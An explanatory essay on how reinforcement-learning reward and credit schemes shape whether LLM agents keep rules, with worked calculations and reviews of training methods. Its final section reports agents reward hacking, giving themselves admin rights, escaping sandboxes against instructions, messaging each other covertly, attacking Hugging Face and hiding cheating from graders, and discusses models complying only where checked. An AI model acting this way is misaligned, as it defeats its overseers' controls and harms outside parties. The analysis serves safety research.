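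Resets protect a non-binding rule well when the cut comes after the agent has followed it, because later failures don't count against the earlier decision. If the cut comes just before the decision, all four continuations start from the same situation, and the expected update is zero when both choices succeed equally often. Resets can also remove the bias against short refusals. In the earlier example of an agent that discovers its server is down, continuations from that point would all fail whether the agent refused or kept trying, so they would produce no update. But this protection covers only the continuations, and the four ordinary attempts still go through a GRPO update that penalizes every action in a failed attempt.

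When the rule is binding, cutting the attempt just before the decision and sampling continuations from there shows that editing works better. With four continuations and no division by the standard deviation, the expected update is −0.048, which is three-quarters of the REINFORCE figure, as usual for a group of four.

The theory behind SRPO implies that resets could even speed up the erosion. Samanta and colleagues prove that learning is more efficient when resets return to states where some action would do substantially better than the policy's average. The locked-file decision is such a state, so a perfect detector would select it for extra training. In practice, though, SRPO prompts the model to identify its first incorrect step, and the model may not flag obeying an instruction as a mistake.

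Better estimates of what caused success can't solve this problem. When following a rule makes success less likely, better estimates only make that clearer, as with PPO's critic. To protect the rule, the developer has to reward the model for following it.

### Grading the steps against a rubric

A rubric can supply that value. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, trained agents without using the final result at all. For each task, a judge model writes criteria based on the instructions and the sampled attempts. It marks each attempt as passing or failing each applicable criterion and names the steps responsible. The attempt's reward is

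R = (passes − failures) / (passes + failures)

GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage per attempt, and DRACO redistributes that advantage over the steps. A step's quality is the fraction of the verdicts citing it that are passes. A step that no verdict cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. Higher-quality steps get more of the credit when the attempt's advantage is positive, and lower-quality steps get more of the blame when it is negative.

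Suppose an attempt has four steps of equal length and an overall advantage of −1 or +1:

| Step | Verdicts that cite it | Quality | Advantage if the attempt gets −1 | Advantage if the attempt gets +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for permission | One pass | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Opens a directory | None | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| Edits the code | One pass, one failure | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| Reports a test that it never ran | One failure | 0 | −2 | 0 |

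The total over the four steps stays at −4 or +4, as under GRPO. The redistribution never changes the sign of an attempt's advantage, so a sound step in a poorly scored attempt gets at most zero credit. VPPO can give such a step positive credit.

If the rubric rewards asking for permission, the request isn't blamed in bad attempts and gets extra credit in good ones. This protects a non-binding rule, but it can also promote requests that don't improve the agent's chance of success, as TACA's correction could for tool calls. The protection is lost when every attempt in a group asks for permission, because DRACO drops any criterion that they all pass. The request then gets an ordinary share of any blame.

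For a binding rule, redistribution isn't enough, because an attempt that breaks the rule may still earn a higher reward. But a criterion for the rule changes the reward itself, much as an explicit penalty would. Suppose a successful attempt passes all four criteria about the task, a failed one passes two, and the judge may also use a fifth criterion for leaving the locked file alone. Before GRPO normalizes them, the rewards are:

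| Attempt | Task criteria only | With a criterion for the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the lock, succeeds | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps the lock, fails | 0 | 0.2 |
| Edits, succeeds | 1 | 0.6 |
| Edits, fails | 0 | −0.2 |
| Average for keeping the lock | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Average for editing | 0.70 | 0.36 |

With the fifth criterion, keeping the lock has the higher average reward, even though the agent still succeeds less often that way. But the margin is small. If the judge missed 30% of the edits, editing would average 0.48 and again have the higher reward. That miss rate is realistic. When Gandhi and colleagues had the agent's own model judge attempts, a single scoring call passed 30.4% of the criteria that their main judge, GPT-5.4, had failed. They therefore required three passing verdicts in the training runs that used this self-judge.

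DRACO raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, from 69.4% to 85.3%. Training on the actual test results raised it to 80.0%. Without step credit, DRACO still reached 82.1%, so most of the improvement came from the rubric rewards. On a harder set with unfamiliar apps, DRACO scored 61.5%, compared with 59.9% for training on test results. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that higher success rates don't show that the credit went to the right steps.

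The experiments with VPPO, DARS and resets measured task success, not whether the agents followed rules. DRACO's experiments come closest to measuring rule-following, because one of the 21 criteria in a fixed rubric was "Protects secret values". The pass rate on this criterion began below 20% and rose early in training, and step credit had its clearest advantage on this criterion. The evidence is limited, because the pass rate came from the judge's verdicts, which the researchers didn't check against human ratings. They also didn't report whether protecting secrets made tasks harder to complete, so this isn't a clear test of a rule that hinders the task.

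## Penalising the violation instead of relying on the outcome

If a judge model misses too many violations, breaking a rule can still earn more reward than following it, even when the judge's rubric includes the rule. For some rules, a simple program can replace the judge, for example by comparing a locked file before and after each command or checking the time before an agent places a phone call. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses programs like these to penalize forbidden actions directly, while keeping the usual reward for success.

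Methods that penalise violations directly rely on bad moves being easier to check than good ones. A program can detect that an agent called a customer outside business hours, but not whether the call brought a billing dispute closer to a settlement. The program needs only the action and the state just before it, whereas prefix credit requires a grader to find the first error in a failed attempt.

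### Two separate signals

The program checks every action. If the action breaks a rule, its tokens get a penalty of λ. If it completes an outstanding required step, such as authenticating a caller, its tokens get a credit of β. The outcome reward still applies to the whole attempt. Li and Shi normalize the per-action signal and the outcome reward separately, then add them.

The penalty applies only to the tokens of the violation, not to the other actions in the attempt. For the locked-file agent, before any normalization, a penalty of λ on each edit adds p (1 − p) λ to the expected update on the "keep" logit.

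The second signal can also teach the agent something when every attempt in a group fails and the outcome reward gives no update. If O is the outcome, Φ is the score for following or breaking rules, and the total reward is O + βΦ, the variance of the rewards in a group is

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When every attempt fails, the first and last terms are zero, so only the middle one remains. Suppose an agent must ask before editing a locked file, and all four of its attempts at a task fail the tests. Asking scores +1, editing without asking scores −1, and β is 0.5.

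| Attempt | Outcome | Advantage from outcome | Rule score | Advantage from rule score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks first | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Asks first | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Edits without asking | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Edits without asking | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The variance of the total reward is 0.25 instead of zero, and training makes asking more likely. If all four had edited without asking, the rule scores would give no update either.

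A positive variance guarantees an update but doesn't determine its direction. If the two attempts that edited the file had passed the tests, the covariance would be −0.5. With β at 0.25, the total reward would be 0.75 for each edit and 0.25 for each request, so training would still favour editing. With β at 0.5, all four totals would be equal and nothing would change. Training would favour asking only with β above 0.5.

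### Outcome-neutral rules

Li and Shi call their rules outcome-neutral, meaning that breaking them doesn't determine whether the agent completes the task. But they write that violations often raise apparent success, because shortcuts tend to settle cases sooner. These two descriptions have different consequences for training.

If following a rule doesn't affect the chance of success, any penalty for breaking it, however small, makes the expected update favour the rule. If breaking the rule raises the chance of success, the outcome reward favours breaking it, and a small penalty only slows the decline in rule-following. A rule to read a file before changing it may well leave the success rate unchanged, but a rule against calling an unresponsive customer again probably lowers it.

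### What the experiments found

Li and Shi first trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules were to check a precondition before acting, to read before changing anything, and not to repeat a request that had just been refused. Models trained on the outcome reward alone learned the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. Adding a penalty for violations made almost all episodes violation-free, and success remained high. The penalised runs also began with very few violation-free episodes, so the outcome reward probably failed to teach these rules rather than weakening an existing habit of following them.

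They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. Here the penalty applied to destructive commands, such as dropping a database. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs.

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Task success | 0.122 ± 0.076 | 0.097 ± 0.060 |
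| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The fall in violations is large compared with the variation between runs, and the agent didn't achieve it by doing less. But success rates were very low with both rewards. An agent that breaks rules several times per episode and succeeds only 12% of the time can't be gaining much from its violations, so a small penalty could easily outweigh the gain. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty can remove a harmful habit. It doesn't show whether the penalty would work if violations greatly increased success, and Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test a more capable model.

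A software-repair experiment comes close to the all-fail example. An 8-billion-parameter agent fixed essentially no bugs, whether it was trained on the outcome reward alone or also received credits for testing and editing and penalties for careless steps. With the outcome reward alone, it took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With the added credits and penalties, that number rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other, while untested edits and repeated errors became rare. The agent can therefore learn from groups in which every attempt fails. Because testing and editing were rewarded directly, the change is weaker evidence that the agent became a better programmer.

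An independent replication would be useful. Li works at Pine AI, which builds agents to make phone calls and handle customer service. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the two authors' direction. One figure for the simulated tasks also lists three runs in its heading but five in its caption.

### How large the penalty must be

For a binding rule, we can calculate the smallest penalty that works. Keeping the lock earns the locked-file agent 0.3 on average. If each edit costs λ and the program detects a share d of edits, editing earns 0.7 − dλ instead of 0.7. The expected update on the "keep" logit is

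p (1 − p) (0.3 − 0.7 + dλ)

This is positive only when

λ > 0.4 / d

If the program detects every edit, the penalty λ must exceed 0.4, which is 40% of the reward for success. At 50% detection it must exceed 0.8, and at 10% detection it must exceed 4. False alarms raise the threshold. If the program detects a share d of the edits and also penalises a share f of the attempts that kept the lock, λ must exceed 0.4 / (d − f).

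These figures assume one edit per attempt and a penalty added directly to the reward. Some versions of GRPO instead divide the outcome and the penalty each by its own standard deviation, so the penalty's weight matters rather than its size in units of reward. In large groups, for an agent that keeps the lock 80% of the time, the penalty must have at least 0.33 times the weight of the outcome if the program detects every edit, and 0.49 times if it detects half of them. The required weight doesn't double, because recording fewer violations also lowers their standard deviation.

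The threshold changes as the agent learns. If the agent gets better at exploiting the edit, so that its chance of success after editing rises to 0.9, a penalty of 0.5 is no longer enough. Reducing the penalty once the agent has learned the rule can also be a mistake. Li and Shi phase out their rule signal once the agent nearly always complies. This is harmless in expectation for a non-binding rule, but once the penalty on locked-file edits drops below 0.4, the outcome reward starts to weaken compliance again.

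A developer can filter attempts instead of setting a penalty. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) describes a method that keeps an attempt for further training only if it succeeded and a rule program would have allowed all its tool calls. For the locked-file agent, 24% of attempts would pass this filter, and none of them edited the locked file. Training the agent to imitate these attempts would strengthen rule-following no matter how much editing the file improves the chance of success, provided that the program detects the edits. But if the agent never succeeds within the rule, the filter leaves no attempts to imitate. A second version of the method can still use some failures, because it trains the agent to prefer an attempt without violations to one with violations on the same task.

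### Why a penalty alone leads to inaction

With no reward for success, an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. Li and Shi tested this on a 30-billion-parameter theorem-proving Qwen model. They removed the outcome reward and penalised only proof steps that produced errors. Task success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. This penalty especially discouraged the model from trying proof steps, because failed steps are a normal part of finding a proof.

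Even with an outcome reward, a penalty can make inaction the best choice if careful attempts sometimes break the rule by accident. Suppose the locked-file agent can also stop immediately and earn 0, and that when it tries to keep the lock, it still changes the file by mistake 10% of the time. With a penalty of λ, the average reward is 0.3 − 0.1λ for trying to keep the lock, 0.7 − λ for editing deliberately and 0 for stopping. Trying to keep the lock is best when λ is between 0.44 and 3, and stopping is best when λ is above 3.

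On a harder task, where trying to keep the lock succeeds only 3% of the time and editing still succeeds 70% of the time, no penalty λ makes trying to keep the lock the best choice. It beats editing only if λ is above 0.74, and beats stopping only if λ is below 0.3. The agent does best by editing the file if λ is below 0.7, and by stopping if λ is higher. A credit for trying to keep the lock can solve this. If each attempt earns an extra 0.1 and λ is 0.8, trying to keep the lock averages 0.05, stopping 0 and editing −0.1.

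The first of Li and Shi's four design rules for avoiding inaction is to penalize specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. An agent penalized for unproductive steps can avoid the penalty by taking none. The second rule is to keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.

The third rule is to pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action. The credit rewards an alternative to the violation, but it can't reliably make up for a badly chosen penalty. When the theorem-proving model got a credit for progress as well as the penalty for errors, two of three runs still collapsed, while the third reached perfect success.

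The fourth rule is that the agent must already try the compliant action sometimes and must not be able to game the check easily. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file, or the write would silently do nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its prompt, so no reward could reinforce reading it. A single scripted demonstration led the model to succeed every time on new versions of the task.

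Li and Shi warn against using a learned judge instead of a program because of the risk of gaming. In a customer-service test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that judged its own actions caught every violation, and only about 6% of the actions it flagged were not violations. Training on those judgements still left 0.94 violations per episode and no successes, compared with 0.38 violations and an average success of 0.33 with the rule program. The comparison is less decisive than these averages suggest, because success across the three program-based runs had a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would produce.

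A further experiment doesn't fit Li and Shi's advice to penalise violations of outcome-neutral rules, meaning rules that don't affect the reward. In simulated airline customer service, generic rules of this kind, such as confirming before a risky call, led the agent to stop making those calls within a few training steps. The agent's low success may explain this collapse. With the outcome reward alone, it earned only about 0.09 early in training, so it would lose little reward by stopping. Rules taken from the airline's actual policies avoided the collapse but didn't beat training on the outcome alone.

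### Letting training adjust the penalty

A developer who uses a fixed penalty has to choose it without knowing how much reward a violation will bring later in training. In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer instead sets a limit on how often violations may happen. The most common form, the Lagrangian method, raises the penalty while violations exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below it.

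Suppose the limit for the locked-file agent is one edit in 100 attempts. The penalty would rise past 0.4, edits would become rarer, and the penalty should eventually settle near 0.4, with an edit rate near 1%. If the program detected only half the edits, the penalty would settle near 0.8 and the true edit rate near 2%. The developer doesn't need to know the gain from editing or the detection rate, but undetected edits don't count towards the limit.

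Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) combined this method with GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They found that the trainer should normalize the reward and each penalty separately before weighting them. If it adds them first, changing one penalty changes the standard deviation of the total, which alters the effective weight of every other term. In the earlier all-fail group, where six attempts left the file alone and two edited it, adding a penalty of 0.05 before normalization gave each edit an advantage of −1.73. With separate normalization and a weight of 0.05, the advantage is about −0.09.

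Adding rewards together before normalizing them can also discard information, as *GDPO* (2026) points out. If one attempt in a pair earns no reward, the normalized advantages are the same whether the other earns one reward or two.

Girgis and colleagues tested their method on a 3-billion-parameter model that plans driving routes from images. Its routes had to stay within the drivable area in at least 99% of scenes. The table gives results for real scenes.

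| Training | Stays within drivable area | Progress along route |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Fixed weights, normalized separately | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| Adaptive penalties, added first | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Adaptive penalties, normalized separately | 92.8% | 0.796 |

With fixed weights, the model made more progress but left the drivable area slightly more often than before training. Adaptive penalties made it safer, and the safest version also made the least progress. None reached the 99% limit, so it was a training target rather than a guarantee. The fixed weights came from the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning, and different weights might have done better.

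### Requiring every update to reduce violations

When the Lagrangian method is given a limit of zero violations, the penalty can rise but never fall, because the number of violations can't go below zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) note in *SB-TRPO* that performance then depends heavily on the starting penalty. If it is too small, the agent remains unsafe for a long time, and if it is too large, the agent may become permanently overcautious.

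Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) requires each update to keep the new policy within a set KL divergence of the old one. If no policy in that region satisfies the limit on violations, CPO enters a recovery phase that only reduces violations and ignores the reward. With a limit of zero, training can spend much of its time in recovery and produce an agent that is safe but accomplishes little.

SB-TRPO (Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation) requires each update to achieve only part of the possible reduction in violations. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20% of episodes and the best single update could bring this down to 12%. With the paper's setting of 0.75, the update must achieve three-quarters of that 8-point reduction, bringing violations down to 14%. Among the updates that do this, the method chooses the one that raises the reward most. In practice, it calculates the best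 step for reward and the best step for safety, then mixes them with just enough weight on safety to meet this requirement.

For the locked-file agent, the 0.4 gain from editing would no longer set a threshold. The reward can influence how the agent reduces its edits, but not whether it does. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, an ideal version of the method converges to zero violations and the highest reward achievable without them, provided some policy can avoid all violations. The practical version relies on estimates from sampled episodes, so it lacks this guarantee.

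They compared it with ten other methods on simulated robots. The table covers two tasks, driving in a circle and reaching a goal among hazards. The score is the average reward, counting any episode that contains a violation as 0.

| Method | Circle: safe episodes | Circle: score | Goal: safe episodes | Goal: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO with adaptive penalty | 86% | 7.5 | 47% | 1.3 |
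| TRPO with adaptive penalty | 81% | 11 | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.3 |

On the harder task, the safest methods earned rewards near or below zero. SB-TRPO balanced reward and safety better, but nearly a third of its episodes still contained a violation. Wagner and colleagues suggest that rare safety signals and noisy estimates limit all the methods, and they recommend additional safeguards in deployment. The robots' networks had only two layers of 64 units, so the experiments give little evidence of how the method would work on a language model.

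### Violations that the checker misses

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, object that a penalty teaches an agent to weigh a violation against its reward rather than to follow the rule. The agent can still break the rule when the reward is large enough, and training applies the penalty only when someone or something notices the violation. They raise the same objection to adaptive penalties. SB-TRPO partly avoids the first problem, since a larger reward doesn't exempt the agent from reducing violations, but it also counts only violations that the checker detects.

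In the locked-file formula, imperfect detection matters most when the agent can tell which situations are checked. Suppose the program checks half of all situations and applies a penalty of 1 for an edit. If the agent can't distinguish checked from unchecked situations, the average update is +0.016 and training strengthens rule-following everywhere. If it can, the update is +0.096 in checked situations and −0.064 in the others. The average is the same, but the agent now learns to keep the lock only where the program checks. Raising the penalty wouldn't help, because it never applies in the unchecked situations.

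The evidence that training produces this kind of conditional behaviour is mixed. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for following company policies only in monitored episodes. Afterwards, the difference between its monitored and unmonitored compliance was much larger. But they had first trained the model to have goals that conflicted with the policies and to treat rules as means to an end. After the same reinforcement learning, a control model without these traits showed no such behaviour in two of three environments, and only some in the third. Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that results differ between models, and that recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does.

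Li and Shi's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about the reward than as a prediction about a particular model. A reward that never applies to unobserved violations can't directly discourage them, but a model can still follow a rule it learned in observed situations when it is unobserved, because it uses the same parameters in both. None of their experiments measured whether the agents kept the rules when they had reason to think no program was checking.

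Baum and colleagues recommend making violations impossible for rules that no gain should override. Suppose the operating system refuses to change a locked file, and an agent that tries can still go on to succeed with probability 0.3. Attempting the edit then earns no more than leaving the file alone, so training needs no penalty to protect the rule. This works only for actions that software can recognize and block, which may not include pointing the tests at an edited copy of the file.

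## What OpenAI reported about training before the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Developers rarely publish what their training runs rewarded. The fullest account linking training incentives to serious rule-breaking is OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, while trying to pass internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

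Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, but their agreement with the company didn't cover how training produced the behaviour, and they didn't check OpenAI's report. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the claims about training.

The July tests were an evaluation, which measures a model without updating it. OpenAI's statements about rewards concern earlier training runs of the models involved, mainly an internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI searched the records of millions of training and evaluation attempts, including the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons.

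### Exploits that earned reward

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a weakness that gave it access to the hidden copy, and it submitted that copy as its answer. This earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

In another task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but its interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly. OpenAI reports that the model got a positive reward in cases like this too.

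Both tasks resemble the locked-file case because the reward depended on the result, not on how the agent got it. The second is more extreme because the agent had no permitted way to succeed, so in the earlier notation Q(keep) was zero.

OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure increased during one of them. Reinforcement would produce this pattern, but so could growing skill, since a model that programs better finds more weaknesses even if it doesn't look for them more often. The chart of probing also covers only part of one run.

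Most of the cheating was milder than these two examples and consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI also says that developers often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard during training to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating. This makes violations hard to penalize, because someone has to define the difference before a program can check for it.

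### Tasks with no permitted solution

OpenAI says it did not mean to give agents impossible tasks. It tries to repair faulty ones, but some still reach training because of unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors. In May 2026, a training task required files from the internet while the agent had no internet access. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution and attacked an internal service to try to get online, but the attack failed. OpenAI doesn't report what reward the attempt received.

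Tasks like this could teach an agent not to stop. This is an inference from how outcome rewards work, and OpenAI doesn't describe it. Under GRPO, if all of a group's attempts at an impossible task earn 0, the rewards don't change the model. But if one attempt breaks a rule and scores, an attempt that stopped and reported the problem gets the same negative advantage as one that kept trying legitimate methods without success.

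How often this happens depends on how common successful violations are. If 0.5% of attempts break a rule and score, only about 4% of groups of eight contain one, so nearly all groups leave the policy unchanged. At 5%, about a third of groups contain one. The pressure against stopping would therefore start small and grow as successful violations become more common.

OpenAI hasn't published the details needed to check this against its records. In its discussion of alignment lessons, the company mentions "positive RL reward" but doesn't specify the algorithm, the baseline or the advantage of any attempt. It also doesn't report how often agents stopped on impossible tasks, or whether they did so less as training went on. OpenAI also redacted some information about the internal model's training from Wijk and colleagues' report, citing intellectual property.

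With those records, a researcher could compare impossible tasks on which the model cheated successfully in at least one attempt with impossible tasks on which it never did. A faster decline in stopping on the first kind would support the reconstruction, although the difference would be harder to detect because training on either kind changes the same parameters.

### Where the persistence may come from

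OpenAI describes persistence as both valuable and risky. The agents taking the ExploitGym cybersecurity test rarely gave up, and many turned to forbidden methods as they went on. For 198 of the test's 898 tasks, no model has ever produced a correct answer. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

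Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. This is weaker evidence about their inclinations, because an agent that runs longer has more chances to find the board.

An agent can learn persistence without ever being rewarded for a violation. Suppose an agent that meets an obstacle stops half the time. On a solvable task, carrying on succeeds 40% of the time. On an impossible one, carrying on leads to a successful violation 1% of the time. Stopping earns 0 on both. The expected updates on the "stop" logit under REINFORCE are

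solvable task: 0.5 × 0.5 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.1

impossible task: 0.5 × 0.5 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.0025

If one task in ten is impossible and the network uses one logit for all obstacles, more than 99% of the pressure against stopping comes from solvable tasks, where carrying on was right. They would still produce 88% of it even if half the attempts that carried on at an impossible task cheated successfully.

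These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how solvable tasks could teach an agent to keep going, while occasional rewards for exploits could teach it what to do once the permitted methods run out. If so, removing every impossible task from training would stop some of the rewarded violations but leave most of the persistence.

### Remembering instructions over long attempts

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. When it reached the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, it often kept trying, whereas previous models would stop and return to the user.

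In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox to make the submission, which earlier models had given up on. The post doesn't describe the rewards used in training, so the change from giving up to persisting is consistent with the calculation above but doesn't confirm it.

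OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long attempts. When it trained the model to remember them, the model "remained aligned through longer rollouts". The post gives no figures for this improvement and doesn't explain the training method. The finding suggests that an agent could break a rule because it lost track of the rule after many steps, even if training never discouraged following it. Changing how an algorithm assigns credit for a failed attempt wouldn't address that problem.

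Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognized that their actions were out of bounds, so forgetting explains little of the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Explanations that need no blame

That agent's reasoning mentions both its peers and the impossible task. Several explanations for the incident could be true even if training never penalized a rule-following action.

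Direct reward for exploits is the mechanism with the clearest support in OpenAI's account. As in the locked-file example with a baseline of 0, rewarding successful exploits makes stopping less likely even if stopping never gets a negative advantage. We therefore can't tell from the reports of rewarded cheating whether training also penalized agents that stopped.

Another explanation is that the agents carried over a habit from legitimate cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It believes this training led agents, in rare cases, to leave messages for one another in shared infrastructure when the tool was switched off. It also believes later training reinforced the behaviour. Some of the agents in the July attack came from a model trained while an earlier message board was in use.

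OpenAI's measurements only partly fit this explanation. In the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, while more serious cases, such as passing unintended data to other agents, rose sharply. If training had rewarded all improvised messages, the overall rate should have risen too. Perhaps only the messages that helped agents score became more common.

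Influence between agents can operate during an evaluation, with no update to the model. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined it. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined at the peak:

| Reason an agent gave (it could give several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or get access to it | 97 |
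| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Another agent's assignment or a division of work | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't inspect these classifications in detail, and the reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its behaviour. On this evidence, most of the agents learned from other agents' messages where to look for an advantage, but they already wanted to pass the test.

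The instructions required agents to use one particular weakness in each target program. The agents took an interest in the scoring program because they mistakenly believed that a grader would read their records to check this. OpenAI's scoring didn't include such a check, so agents could have passed by submitting answers they had obtained another way. A training run with the same scoring would reward that violation. The agents' behavior also bears on Baum and colleagues' objection to penalties, because the agents expected to be disqualified for cheating and many responded by trying to hide it from the grader they imagined.

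### Restraint that remained

Some agents held back. One recognized the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked for permission on the message board. A different agent objected that the email would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had asked obeyed.

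At least one agent still asked permission before a doubtful step, but it asked other agents. In about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none where an agent alerted one. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no user to tell. If training environments also have no one who can answer, asking permission there earns no reward.

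After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and system prompts that OpenAI uses in its products. Training had evidently not erased the model's ability to stay within bounds. But at least one of those prompts explicitly encourages the model to do so, and the software changed too, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would behave with only a brief statement of the rule.

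### Changes to training and later models

OpenAI plans to put more weight on scoring behaviour, in addition to results, in reinforcement learning. The plan includes wider use of reward models that discourage unsafe actions, fewer exploitable graders, and fixed thresholds for stepping in when misbehaviour appears during a training run. It also includes training models to be more honest about possible failures. This is the part of the plan closest to rewarding an agent for stopping and saying that a task can't be done, although the plan doesn't mention such a reward.

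Finding the right amount of persistence remained difficult. In late September, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it said was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when the model runs into difficulty on a task. That trade-off is the same choice between stopping and carrying on, but neither article attributes the model's problem to a particular reward.

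In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg reported that the company had resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, having first cut off their internet access. Baum and colleagues recommend this kind of barrier, but the agents got past one in July.
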